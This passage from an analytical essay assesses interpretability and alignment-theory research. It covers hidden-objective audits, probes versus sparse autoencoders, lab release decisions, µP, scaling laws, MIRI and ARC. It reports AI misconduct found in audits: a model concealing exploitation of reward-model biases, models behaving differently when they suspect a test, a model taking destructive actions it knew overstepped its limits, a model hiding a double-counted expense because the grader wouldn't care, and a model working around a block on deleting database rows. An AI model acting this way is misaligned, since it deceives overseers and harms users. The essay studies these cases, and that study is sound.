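Moving the date has the same effect as changing h after the fact. A supporter who originally expected 40 per cent a year, and now says that 10 per cent was always more realistic, raises his belief from 7 to 37 per cent without any new evidence that the programme works. He may have good reasons, such as the problem turning out to be harder than anyone thought. But the slower rate then applies to the future as well. At 10 per cent a year, the chance of a payoff in the next five years is 0.37 × 0.41, or about 15 per cent, compared with about 7 per cent at the original rate. So even the patient supporter should expect no payoff in the next five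 years, and has to argue that the eventual payoff would be large enough to justify the wait.

The calculation also helps explain why proxy tasks are appealing. If a productive programme has a 40 per cent chance each year of succeeding at a good intermediate task, five years of failure at that task are as informative as about 24 years without a payoff that has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year. The comparison holds only while success at the task predicts success at the final goal.

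In real programmes, payoffs vary in size, and the chance of one may rise as researchers learn. An unproductive programme can also produce something that looks like a payoff, especially if nobody compares it with a simpler method. A single payoff therefore doesn't prove that a real programme is productive, as it does in the calculation, because it might only show that the researchers are clever.

### What a lab could state in advance

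A lab can avoid much of this trouble by writing down, before a programme starts, how it will judge the results. It would need to name a date, a baseline (the simpler method that the research has to beat), a result that would count as failure, and an outside judge.

A lab whose research programme promises tools for finding hidden faults in models might commit to a contest at the end of 2028. An outside body would plant one fault in each of ten models and keep the answers secret. One team would use the new tools, while an equally skilled team with the same time and computing power would use only prompts and the models' written reasoning. The programme would fail the test unless the team with the tools found at least three more faults than the other.

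Ten models would be too few. If the tools were useless and each team had a 60 per cent chance of finding any given fault, the team with the tools would still win by three or more about one time in eight. With 40 models and a margin of 12, a win by luck would be very unlikely. The judge should also choose the kinds of fault, because researchers who know what to expect may build tools that find only those.

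Anthropic aims to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. To make that goal testable, the company would also have to define "reliably" and find a way to count the problems, since nobody knows how many a model has. Researchers can plant a known number of faults in a model, but tools that find those may still miss faults that arise naturally.

Research that seeks general understanding needs a different test, because the lab may not know what the results will be good for. A team that claims its findings will outlast today's models could still predict which ones will hold in the next model, and record those predictions before anyone trains it. Outside specialists could then check the predictions and compare them with guesses from engineers who have never studied a model's insides. The team would fail the test if its predictions were no more accurate than the engineers' guesses.

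A programme that fails such a test need not end. The lab could decide beforehand that one failure halves the budget and a second closes the project, or that it will continue for a stated reason. The outside judge should have no stake in the result and should publish failures as well as successes. If the lab could dismiss the judge, or were the only one to receive the judge's reports, the process would be little better than an internal review.

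DeepMind's team accepts that some exploration will not fit any of these criteria. A lab could set aside a fixed share of its budget for projects with no stated payoff and judge them together after ten years. Even then, it should draw conclusions cautiously, because a whole set of long shots can fail through bad luck alone.

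## What has interpretability delivered so far?

Interpretability researchers have had enough time and money to produce results that people can check. AI companies ran most of the studies, often on their own models, so it matters who tested a tool as well as how well it performed. It matters even more what the tool was compared with, because a new method deserves credit only for what it achieves beyond simpler ones.

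### Auditing models

Amodei's example of a planted fault comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic. Developers often use reward models, programs that score an AI model's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, and trained an AI model on made-up documents describing them. They then trained it to exploit some of the biases and to conceal this. The model also exploited biases that its training had never rewarded, so it had apparently learned to seek high scores in general.

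In one experiment, four teams had three days to work out what was wrong with a language model. The three that succeeded had access to the model's weights and its training data. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it failed. Measuring how much interpretability helped would have required a team with the training data but not the weights.

*AuditBench*, by Sheshadri and colleagues (2026), better separates the effects of different tools. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a particular country. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. White-box tools, which read a model's internals, sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, which use only prompts and answers. Some tools that looked useful on their own did not improve the agent's results. A skilled person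 might get more out of the white-box tools than the agent did. Still, this is better evidence than the earlier contest, and it is less favourable to interpretability.

Anthropic's September 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 examined the model's tendency to recognise tests, a problem that nobody had deliberately introduced. When Jack Lindsey's team weakened the internal patterns associated with this tendency, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0 per cent to roughly 8 per cent.

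Anthropic designed the tests to bring out bad behaviour, so the 8 per cent does not estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. It does suggest that the original zero understated the model's tendency to misbehave. Interfering with a model's internals can also cause general damage, which might explain part of the increase, though damage seems more likely to produce confused answers than purposeful misconduct. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment because Anthropic does not release the model's weights.

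More realistic tests reduce the need to look inside a model, but they don't remove it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used new methods to make its tests of Claude Opus 5 more realistic, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reprints the findings. The model mentioned that it might be in a test in only 9.8 per cent of runs of the main evaluation. But when testers asked it to tell real transcripts from synthetic copies, it was right 95 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for Opus 4.7. The institute concluded that it could not be confident that good results reflected behaviour in real use, since there is some evidence that models can act on a suspicion that they are being tested without stating it.

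### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team mainly aimed to build sparse autoencoders for larger models and study the basic science of the method. About a year later, the team made this research a lower priority, partly because sparse autoencoders did poorly on a practical task.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained detectors to spot harmful intent in users' prompts, then tested them on prompts that used different jailbreaks from those in training. They compared ordinary linear probes, which use the full list of activations, with detectors that use only a few of the feature strengths from a sparse autoencoder. They expected the sparse autoencoder version to handle new jailbreaks better, because a detector that relies on a few meaningful features should be harder to mislead with coincidences in the training examples. Instead,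 the linear probes were nearly perfect and the sparse autoencoder version did worse. The researchers had worked on sparse autoencoders for a long time and had good reason to hope for the opposite result, which makes this one easier to believe.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison, on 113 datasets, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They chose difficult conditions that they thought would favour sparse autoencoders, such as very few training examples or many wrong labels, but simple probes did better on average under every condition. Simple methods also did about as well as sparse autoencoders in the other uses they tried, including spotting poor-quality data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that they had really wanted sparse autoencoders to win, and that promising results repeatedly fooled them until they tried hard to find a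 strong baseline.

Some earlier studies had been more encouraging. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* mentions one that used features to remove bias from a classifier and another that used them to find misaligned preferences. But each study examined a single example in detail, and some had weaker baselines than others.

Sparse autoencoders also did badly at steering in *AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025), which tested methods on two versions of Google's open model Gemma 2. Christopher Potts, a co-author, has defended the field against its sceptics. *AxBench* also measured detection, by how often a method gives a passage containing a concept a higher score than a passage without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Sparse autoencoders averaged about 0.70, while a much simpler method scored about 0.94. The simpler method takes the difference between the average activations for passages with the concept and the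 average for passages without it.

*AxBench* used an AI judge to score steering methods out of 2, based on whether the output expressed the intended concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. Sparse autoencoders averaged about 0.17, while asking the model to include the concept scored about 0.89. Arad and colleagues (2025) later showed that choosing features more carefully makes steering two to three times as effective, so poor feature choice was part of the problem. But tripling the sparse autoencoders' score would bring it only to about 0.5.

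Sparse autoencoders may do worse than linear probes partly because they only approximate the model's activations. A linear probe uses the full activations, including information that the approximation leaves out and that a detector using only the feature strengths would miss.

One good objection to these results is that in all the main comparisons, the researchers already knew which concept they wanted and had labelled examples of it. Peng and colleagues (2025) argue that sparse autoencoders are for discovering unknown concepts rather than acting on known ones, and a linear probe cannot find something that nobody has thought to look for. In June 2025, for example, OpenAI researchers trained a model on a narrow set of bad answers and found that it misbehaved much more widely. They compared its features before and after training and found that one associated with a "toxic persona" had become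 more active. They did not have to guess in advance that the explanation involved a persona. However, Kantamneni and colleagues tested a few exploratory tasks of this kind and found no clear advantage for sparse autoencoders there either. Sparse autoencoders could be worth having for discovering unknown concepts, but so far only a handful of cases support this.

### Learning how models work

These comparisons don't count against research that aims at understanding. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers led by Leo Gao published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which explains how some small models do simple tasks. In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to very many others, so it is hard to trace any one neuron's effect on the output. The researchers trained models in which most of the weights had to be exactly zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight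 in 1,000 was nonzero.

Researchers found a small circuit that one of OpenAI's models uses, when completing computer code, to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron becomes active at any quotation mark, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model writes. When the researchers disabled everything outside this circuit, the model could still do the task.

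Across such tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. The explanations are convincing, but the tasks are very easy. A sparse model also needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model that performs as well, which makes the method impractical for commercial chatbots. OpenAI hopes to use sparse models to explain parts of ordinary ones, but that work is preliminary.

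In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied a commercial model to investigate whether language models have something like the global workspace proposed for the brain. Most of what the brain does is hidden from us, such as the adjustments that keep us upright. We can describe and deliberately use only a small part of it, such as a plan to go shopping. According to global workspace theory, a thought becomes available to us in this way when it enters a shared workspace that many parts of the brain can access.

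They looked for it with a tool called the Jacobian lens, which estimates what a model's internal state disposes it to say. Suppose h(ℓ,t) is the list of activations at layer ℓ when the model is processing word t. The researchers calculate how a small change in it would affect the activations in the final layer, at that word and at every later word t′. They then average over positions in 1,000 varied texts:

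J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final,t′) / ∂h(ℓ,t)

Multiplying an activation by J(ℓ) converts it into the form that the final layer uses, and the model's output step then turns the result into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The words with the highest scores roughly describe the internal state. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five, these words included "halfway" and "done", although neither appeared in the prompt or the answer. Averaging picks out what the state generally makes the model likely to say, rather than what it leads to in one text.

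When the researchers suppressed this part of the model's activity, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. They therefore think this activity serves some of the functions of a workspace. They do not claim that the model is built like a brain. A brain's workspace depends on circulating signals, whereas information in a language model passes through the layers in one direction each time the model produces a word.

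The best evidence for the theory is a prediction it made. If a model uses the same internal states for silent reasoning as for producing text, then changing what it would say should also change how it reasons. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, though they had not trained that behaviour directly. When they removed the new internal patterns, most of the improvement disappeared. Merely redescribing the model's activity would have given no reason to expect these results.

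Outsiders have checked some of the work. Anthropic invited comments from Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped to develop the workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they report that the paper was still changing during their exchanges with Lindsey, partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the research does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that question. They also admit that their tool can only name concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and that its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

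### Products and other sciences

Linear probes are among the oldest interpretability tools and have the clearest commercial use. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio described them in 2016, and AI companies now use them to help block dangerous requests. A probe uses activations the model already computes, so running it adds almost no computation.

Suppose a company receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A probe catches 95 of them but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless requests, or about 20,000. Blocking everything it flags would anger customers, but the company can pass the flagged requests to a larger, more accurate classifier, which then checks about 20,000 requests instead of a million.

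Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system of this kind. Anthropic says the system cut computing costs by a factor of 40 compared with its earlier classifier, and refused only 0.05 per cent of requests in real traffic. Google DeepMind also uses probes in Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár and colleagues report that existing designs often failed on long inputs after training on short ones, so they had to develop better designs before the probes could be used. These are the companies' own figures, but continued use is some evidence that the filters work, because companies have a strong reason to stop paying to run filters that don't work.

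Interpretability has also taught people something they did not know. Schut and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for directions in the program's activations that separated good lines of play from bad ones. They treated these directions as possible concepts, and kept only those that were uncommon in human games and that another program could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to some of them, and then attempted new positions, where all four improved. With four players and no comparison group, the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the concepts rather than from practice. Still, these players are among the best in the world, and few people could have taught them much.

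Goodfire sells interpretability as a product. In February 2026 it raised $150m at a valuation of $1.25bn, which reflects investors' expectations rather than what the tools can do. It worked with the Japanese company Rakuten to build a system that detects personal information in customers' messages. Goodfire reported that detectors based on sparse autoencoder features worked best for this task, contrary to the pattern in the academic comparisons. The exception may be real, since Goodfire had to train the detectors on artificial messages and test them on real ones, but this is the company's account of its own product, not an independent test.

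Goodfire has also said that it roughly halved a model's false statements by using probes to reward accuracy during training. This is useful to customers, but Amodei warned that the practice could make interpretability tools less reliable as an independent check. Goodfire and its partner Prima Mente also reported that a model for detecting Alzheimer's disease from blood samples relied on the lengths of DNA fragments. Other scientists will have to establish whether fragment length is a reliable sign of the disease.

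### Release decisions

In February 2026, Anthropic was still experimenting with interpretability as a practical way to investigate Claude Opus 4.6. It tried sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs, which map how features lead to an output. It also tried activation oracles, models that answer questions about another model's activations. By the summer, such analysis was a regular part of Anthropic's system cards, the long safety reports it publishes with new models.

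Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 without fully resolving a problem that its analysis had found. According to the technology site All Things How, fewer than 1 per cent of transcripts in the model's basic audit mentioned a test. But when Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of test awareness, deception increased more than it had in earlier models. Anthropic said that this needed further work.

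Interpretability tools helped explain bad behaviour in Claude Mythos 5. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to finish a user's task, and Anthropic found signs that it was aware of overstepping as it did so. Such awareness would change the remedy, because a model that deletes a file knowing it shouldn't probably needs different training, while one that deletes it by mistake may need better information.

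To study Opus 5, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which turns a model's activations into short English descriptions. A Claude-based investigator compared these descriptions with what the model had written. In one case, the model was checking expenses and noticed that it was about to count a receipt twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would include both charges and mention the overlap. At the same point, the descriptions included "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final report gave the inflated total without mentioning the overlap. A careful reader could have caught this omission from the text alone, but only the descriptions suggested a reason for it.

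In another case, a policy block stopped the model from deleting database rows, and the model worked around it. The descriptions suggested that the model believed the user had approved this, although the user had not. If so, the model was acting on a false belief rather than defying its instructions.

These descriptions are evidence, but the tool may produce a plausible sentence that misrepresents the activations. Anthropic analysed an earlier version of Opus 5 than the one it released, and used Claude to investigate and summarise the findings before people reviewed them. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique of an earlier report, warns that evaluators from the same model family may agree because they share the same assumptions, a concern that also applies here.

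In July, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic misalignment as very low for Opus 5. In September, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the rating to low, citing incidents the company had recently disclosed. So the most important change in Anthropic's assessment that year came from events outside the interpretability programme.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept the rating at low and relied on the company's August risk report. The main evidence of good behaviour in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) is an automated audit that tests the model in thousands of simulated scenarios. The research organisation METR also tested Opus 5.5 before its release, but METR (2026) says its summary does not assess the model's alignment. Interpretability therefore had a supporting role and was not the main source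 of the rating or the headline evidence for Opus 5.5.

Figures Anthropic published in November show how useful that supporting role could be. For each audit transcript, an investigator with interpretability tools looked for signs that the model privately believed it was being tested, and an AI judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the belief seemed to affect a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 32 per cent of transcripts reached this level for Opus 5, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 43 per cent for the newer Mythos 5.2. If the scores are roughly right, more than a third of the transcripts in Opus 5.5's most important alignment test may show how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested.

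But they do not show whether that belief made the model behave better or worse. cheema complains that the Mythos 5.2 report gives little or no estimate of this effect, which the Sonnet 4.5 audit measured. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the model's suspicion makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The company says it uses monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and outside testing alongside interpretability.

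### Amodei's 2027 target

Anthropic is not close to showing that interpretability can "reliably detect most model problems". That would require knowing what share of problems the tools find, and Anthropic's account of its Opus 5 analysis doesn't include that figure. The analysis started mostly from transcripts that other monitoring systems had already flagged as concerning, so the tools mostly helped to explain problems rather than detect them. In *AuditBench*, where researchers know how many faults there are, an AI investigator did better without white-box tools than with them.

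Anthropic could still meet a weaker version of the goal. Its tools have gone from experiments to routine use within a year, and AI investigators let the company examine far more transcripts than people could read. By the end of 2027, the tools may well provide a useful second check on most serious incidents. That would be valuable, but explaining most known incidents would not show that the tools can detect most problems in models that appear to behave well.

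Amodei does not appear to have changed the target publicly, but in September 2026 he listed interpretability among the things he wanted more time for. This suggests he is not very confident that the work will be finished on schedule.

Interpretability matters more as the main alternative, reading a model's written reasoning, becomes less reliable. Reading that reasoning is the easiest way to find out why a model did something, and it was enough to explain Gemini's apparent self-preservation and to reveal the reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the written reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor. If models write down less of their reasoning, or write it in a form that people cannot follow, this method will miss more.

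This strengthens the case for funding research on internals, but it isn't evidence that the research will succeed. Developers could also try to keep written reasoning readable, for example by not rewarding models for hiding it during training. A company might sensibly do both. The worst outcome would be for a company to let written reasoning deteriorate because it expected better tools for reading activations to arrive in time.

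### Which payoffs needed the foundational programme?

Simple tools produced most of the practical benefits. The filters in deployed products use probes, whose basic design is ten years old. The Sonnet 4.5 audit used a pattern that researchers found with one pair of prompts, and the chess researchers also looked for simple directions in a program's activations. None of this work required fully reverse-engineering a network. It did rely on the discovery that networks often represent a concept as a direction in their activations, which came from basic research, much of it done before the current programme began.

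Sparse autoencoders were the foundational programme's main practical product, but they have usually done worse than simpler methods when people already know what they are looking for. They were more useful in OpenAI's discovery of the toxic persona, and perhaps in Goodfire's work, if independent researchers confirm its results.

The gains in understanding are easier to attribute to the labs' foundational research. OpenAI would only have built models this expensive to run in order to understand them, and Anthropic's workspace study set out to answer a general question about how models think. However, the Jacobian lens used in that study refines the logit lens, a simple method that an independent blogger published in 2020.

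Natural language autoencoders are probably the best candidate for a practical benefit that only the interpretability programme could have produced, because they come from years of work on translating activations into concepts. They have already suggested motives that the models did not write down. But in the Opus 5 report, Anthropic did not compare its investigator with one that had only the transcripts, and sparse autoencoders lost this kind of comparison.

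## What has theoretical work delivered so far?

Deep learning theory has already saved developers money, but alignment theorists have so far produced theorems and research plans rather than methods that developers use.

### Tuning a large model through a small one

Before training a network, developers have to choose its hyperparameters, the settings that training does not adjust. One of the most important is the learning rate, the step size η in the training rule. When a single run costs millions of dollars, developers cannot afford to train the model several times with different learning rates and keep the best result. They would rather tune a small model and copy its settings to the large one, but this ordinarily fails because the best settings shift as a network gets wider (has more neurons in each layer). In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang and colleagues (2022) found that the best learning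 rate for a simple image classifier changed roughly tenfold between widths of 256 and 8,192.

A very small network shows why. Suppose it computes

f(x) = (v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + … + vₙuₙ)x

where n is the width and the u's and v's are weights. Developers usually start the u's at random values of about 1 and the v's at random values of about 1/√n. Positive and negative terms partly cancel, so the sum is about 1 at any width. In one training step, each v becomes v + θu and each u becomes u + θv, where θ depends on the data and the network's error. The new sum contains the term θ(u₁² + … + uₙ²). Squares are never negative, so nothing cancels and the term is about θn. The same step therefore changes the output by about 100θ at width 100 and by about 10,000θ at width 10,000.

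Maximal update parametrisation, or µP, is a set of rules for changing each layer's starting values and learning rate with width. In this example, a developer who follows µP starts the v's at about 1/n, divides their learning rate by n and multiplies the learning rate of the u's by n. The main change to the sum is then

(θ/n)(u₁² + … + uₙ²) + θn(v₁² + … + vₙ²)

The squared u's add up to about n and the squared v's to about 1/n, so each term is about θ. The output therefore changes by about 2θ at any width, so a learning rate that works for a narrow network also works for a wide one.

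Lowering the learning rate for the whole network would work less well. In a transformer, the numbers that represent each word change by about the same amount per step at any width, so a rate low enough to keep the output stable would leave them almost untrained. In a series of papers called Tensor Programs, theorists found the right rule for each layer by studying networks as their width goes to infinity. As Simon and colleagues explain, every workable rule either freezes the network's internal features or, like µP, keeps them changing during training.

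Yang, then at Microsoft, and his colleagues used µP to tune a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights. They searched for good settings on a model 168 times smaller, using 7 per cent of the compute needed to train the large model once. The tuned model did better than OpenAI's published version on most of the tests they highlighted, and was comparable overall to a model twice its size. They also tuned BERT-large, a language model with 350 million weights, by searching for settings on a model with 13 million. All the tuning took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. When they copied settings to BERT-large without µP, training broke down.

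The GPT-3 comparison may overstate the benefit. The team trained its model at higher numerical precision than OpenAI had used, and the older version it retrained for comparison accidentally had a different design. A translation experiment is cleaner because both approaches used the same amount of compute, which allowed five trials on the full-size model with direct tuning or 64 on a model a quarter as wide with µP. The main gain from µP was reliability. The median search scored 35.3 with µP and 35.0 with direct tuning, but a search at the 25th percentile still scored 35.3 with µP and only 33.6 with direct tuning.

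µP does not cover every setting. Those that stop a model from memorising its training data depend on how much data there is, so developers cannot simply copy them. Nor does the theory fully explain why the method works so well. The small model has to be wide enough for its best settings to match the large one's, yet narrow enough to perform much worse, since otherwise nobody would need the large one. Simon and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 suggesting that the best settings depend on a few statistics that settle down quickly as networks widen. Researchers have also extended the approach to depth, the number of layers. AI companies rarely publish their training recipes, so outsiders cannot tell how many of them were using µP in 2026.

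### Scaling laws and their correction

Scaling laws came from measurement rather than derivation. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan showed that a language model's error falls along a smooth curve as its size, data and computing power grow. For computing power C, the curve has the form

L = aC^(−b)

where L is the error and researchers fit a and b to smaller runs. If b is 0.05, ten times as much computing power lowers the error by about 11 per cent. A company can use the curve to estimate how good a large model will be before paying for it.

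Developers also used scaling laws to decide how to divide their computing power between a larger model and more data. In 2022, a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann concluded that the OpenAI researchers had got this wrong. Suppose a developer has 100 times as much computing power as before:

| Advice | Increase in model size | Increase in training data |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020 | About 29 times | About 3.5 times |
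| DeepMind, 2022 | About 10 times | About 10 times |

DeepMind tested its advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. Chinchilla outperformed the company's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and took about the same computing power to train. The team attributed the discrepancy between the two studies partly to the earlier study's learning rates, which had not followed a schedule suited to the length of each run. Both studies found smooth curves, but developers who followed the earlier study's advice built models that were too large for their data.

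Even the corrected advice minimises only the cost of training. A company with many customers may prefer a smaller model trained on more data, because each answer then costs less to produce. In 2026, Simon and colleagues still count scaling laws among the ways theory helps developers allocate computing power. But scaling laws describe a pattern without explaining it, as Kepler's laws of planetary motion did before Newton. Nobody can reliably predict the exponent b from the data and the design of the network. Recent work suggests that b may also depend on the training method. If so, developers would need to refit the curve when they change methods.

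### Is a scientific theory on its way?

Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging. They point to simplified networks whose training mathematicians can solve exactly, to the study of infinitely wide networks, which led to µP, and to regularities such as scaling laws. They also cite evidence that different networks tend to learn similar internal representations.

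One of their best examples concerns the theorem that each step reduces the error if the step size η is less than 2/M, where M is an upper limit on how fast the slope can change. Researchers measured this rate of change, called sharpness, while training real networks on all their data at every step. It rose to about 2/η, the limit of the guarantee, and stayed there. On a simple bowl-shaped error curve, exceeding that limit would make the network swing back and forth more and more widely until training failed, but the real networks' error kept falling over the long run.

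Theorists later worked out that the swings themselves make training stable again, by pushing the network towards regions where the slope changes more slowly. By 2025, they could write equations that closely predicted the path of the weights in realistic networks. Those predictions could have failed, so their success is the kind of evidence a science needs. However, the equations mainly describe training on all the data at once. Companies use a small batch at each step and more complicated update rules, and theorists have only partly extended the account to those methods.

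Simon and colleagues largely agree with sceptics that practice has mostly run ahead of theory. They write that developers still find most training methods by trial and error and that theory "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". For example, nobody can fully explain why Adam and Muon, two popular update rules, train language models better than plain gradient descent does. Researchers have sought a theory for decades, but Simon and colleagues answer that major sciences usually take that long and that theorists now have far more successful systems to measure. Engineers likewise built steam engines before physicists developed thermodynamics, which then explained much more than engines.

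Sceptics are right that theory has mostly trailed practice, but µP shows that theorists can sometimes get ahead. Predicting a scaling law's exponent before anyone measures it would be a good test of future theory, and Simon and colleagues list it as an open problem. They expect theorists to solve it and the other problems on their list within the next decade.

### Deconfusion at MIRI

Alignment theorists at MIRI thought that people lacked the concepts to ask the right questions about advanced AI. Nate Soares, who then led the nonprofit, called its aim "deconfusion" in MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. He meant getting to the point where people can think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. He gave the example that even the best mathematicians in 1700 could not make sense of subtracting infinity from both sides of an equation, but later ones developed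 concepts that removed the confusion. MIRI hoped to do the same for agency and optimisation, including puzzles about agents that are part of their own environment.

Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real reasoner does. In 2016, MIRI published a method called logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The researchers proved that no efficient betting strategy could make unlimited money from these probabilities while risking only a limited amount. But the method is far too slow to use, and it was never meant as a tool for developers.

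By 2018 MIRI had begun new work that addressed the same confusions partly through software and experiments. Soares wrote that one theme was a search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization". MIRI kept most of this work private by default, so outsiders cannot judge how good it was. In December 2020, MIRI announced that progress had been slower than its leaders had hoped and that they no longer had enough confidence in the work to continue. In early 2024 it made public communication and policy its priorities, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe. The 2020 decision was a judgement on MIRI's own research. The 2024 decision is weaker evidence that the questions were bad ones, because it also depended on how fast MIRI expected AI to advance.

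### Estimating behaviour without sampling it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), another nonprofit, wants to explain neural networks well enough to predict how they will behave in new situations. Its founder, Paul Christiano, came back to lead it in 2026 and set out the plan in *Returning to ARC*. If researchers understood why a model gives accurate answers during training, they might be able to tell when it would stop doing so. They could find, for example, that it answers truthfully only when its inputs look like training.

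ARC's explanations would use heuristic arguments, which resemble proofs but allow you to assume that two things are unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives an example from number theory. Suppose you want to estimate what share of the numbers up to about a billion have an even number of prime factors. You check 1,000 at random and find that 520 do. An opinion pollster would estimate 52 per cent for the whole billion. With a heuristic argument, you would start by assuming that each number is equally likely to have an even or odd number of prime factors, independently of the others. The 1,000 results are then no evidence about the rest, so your estimate stays at almost exactly 50 per cent.

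The assumption may be wrong. ARC hopes that whenever such an estimate fails badly, someone can find the reason and add it to the argument. The estimate is attractive for AI safety because it never relies on untested behaviour resembling tested behaviour, which matters when models can recognise tests.

ARC's latest major result applies this idea to simple networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate a network's average output without running any inputs through it. For example, one common type of neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the inputs follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ, the neuron's average output is exactly σ/√(2π), or about 0.40σ. Averaging its outputs for 100 random inputs would typically give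 an error of about 0.06σ.

A whole network is harder, because after the first layer the values no longer follow a bell curve and the neurons' outputs are related. Wu and colleagues describe these values with numbers called cumulants. The first cumulants are averages, the second measure spread and how pairs of neurons vary together, and the higher ones measure departures from a bell curve. The method calculates how each layer changes the cumulants, through to the output.

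To reach a typical error of ε in a network of width n, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best method takes time proportional to n/ε² if ε is small enough and the neurons follow certain simple formulas. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, the method was in some cases over 100 times better than sampling. Its advantage grew for rarer events, which is promising for safety because a tester would need about a million samples to see a one-in-a-million failure once.

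But these networks were untrained. Training creates structure that can break the assumption of independence, and a dangerous tendency would be part of that structure. Christiano wrote that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard. The ARC researcher wrote that the team did not fully understand even one non-trivial example of using such structure to improve an estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". ARC had earlier studied rare outputs in more complicated models, but according to *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, it then moved to simpler ones to develop the theory.

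Even a complete explanation of a model would not settle what people should want it to do. One reader objected that a model's weights leave out facts about people and circumstances that affect whether an action matches someone's intentions. The ARC researcher says the most neglected part of the agenda is what to align a model to. He thinks ARC's tools could help train a model towards an agreed goal, but he also thinks nobody will be able to test them for years.

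Christiano thinks it is very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but less than 50 per cent likely that finding such explanations is practical. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will realise this within 6 to 12 months. These specific estimates make ARC's current work easier to judge than MIRI's private research was.

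### Who pays for alignment theory?

Governments, charities and AI companies all fund alignment theory done outside the companies. The UK AI Security Institute started a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15m, and Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business provided computing power. The fund later grew to £27m, including £5.6m from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute received more than 800 applications and chose 60, which works out at about £450,000 per project.

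Some of this money clearly pays for theory, though not all of it does. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could help control AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are developing a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution, so that developers can better predict what kind of model they will get. Their project is both deep learning theory and alignment research.

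OpenAI's Mia Glaese told Computer Weekly that no single organisation could solve the hardest problems alone and that "we need independent teams testing different assumptions". OpenAI's £5.6m is about a fifth of the fund, but equals only about three and a half hours of its 2025 research and development spending. This comparison excludes alignment research inside the company, so it shows only that supporting outside research was cheap for OpenAI.

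The UK AI Security Institute had promised to open another funding round for *The Alignment Project* in summer 2026. According to a later notice on the project's page, a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Theorists whose work takes ten years may find it hard to rely on funding like this.

### Why training theory found customers first

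The record of the theory of training does not show that companies adopted it sooner because it is better work, though they may have. Kaplan's team gave misleading advice about model size, and companies found scaling laws useful before anyone could explain them. Wu and colleagues have proved more about their estimates than anyone has about scaling laws, but they estimate the average output of an untrained network, which no company needs.

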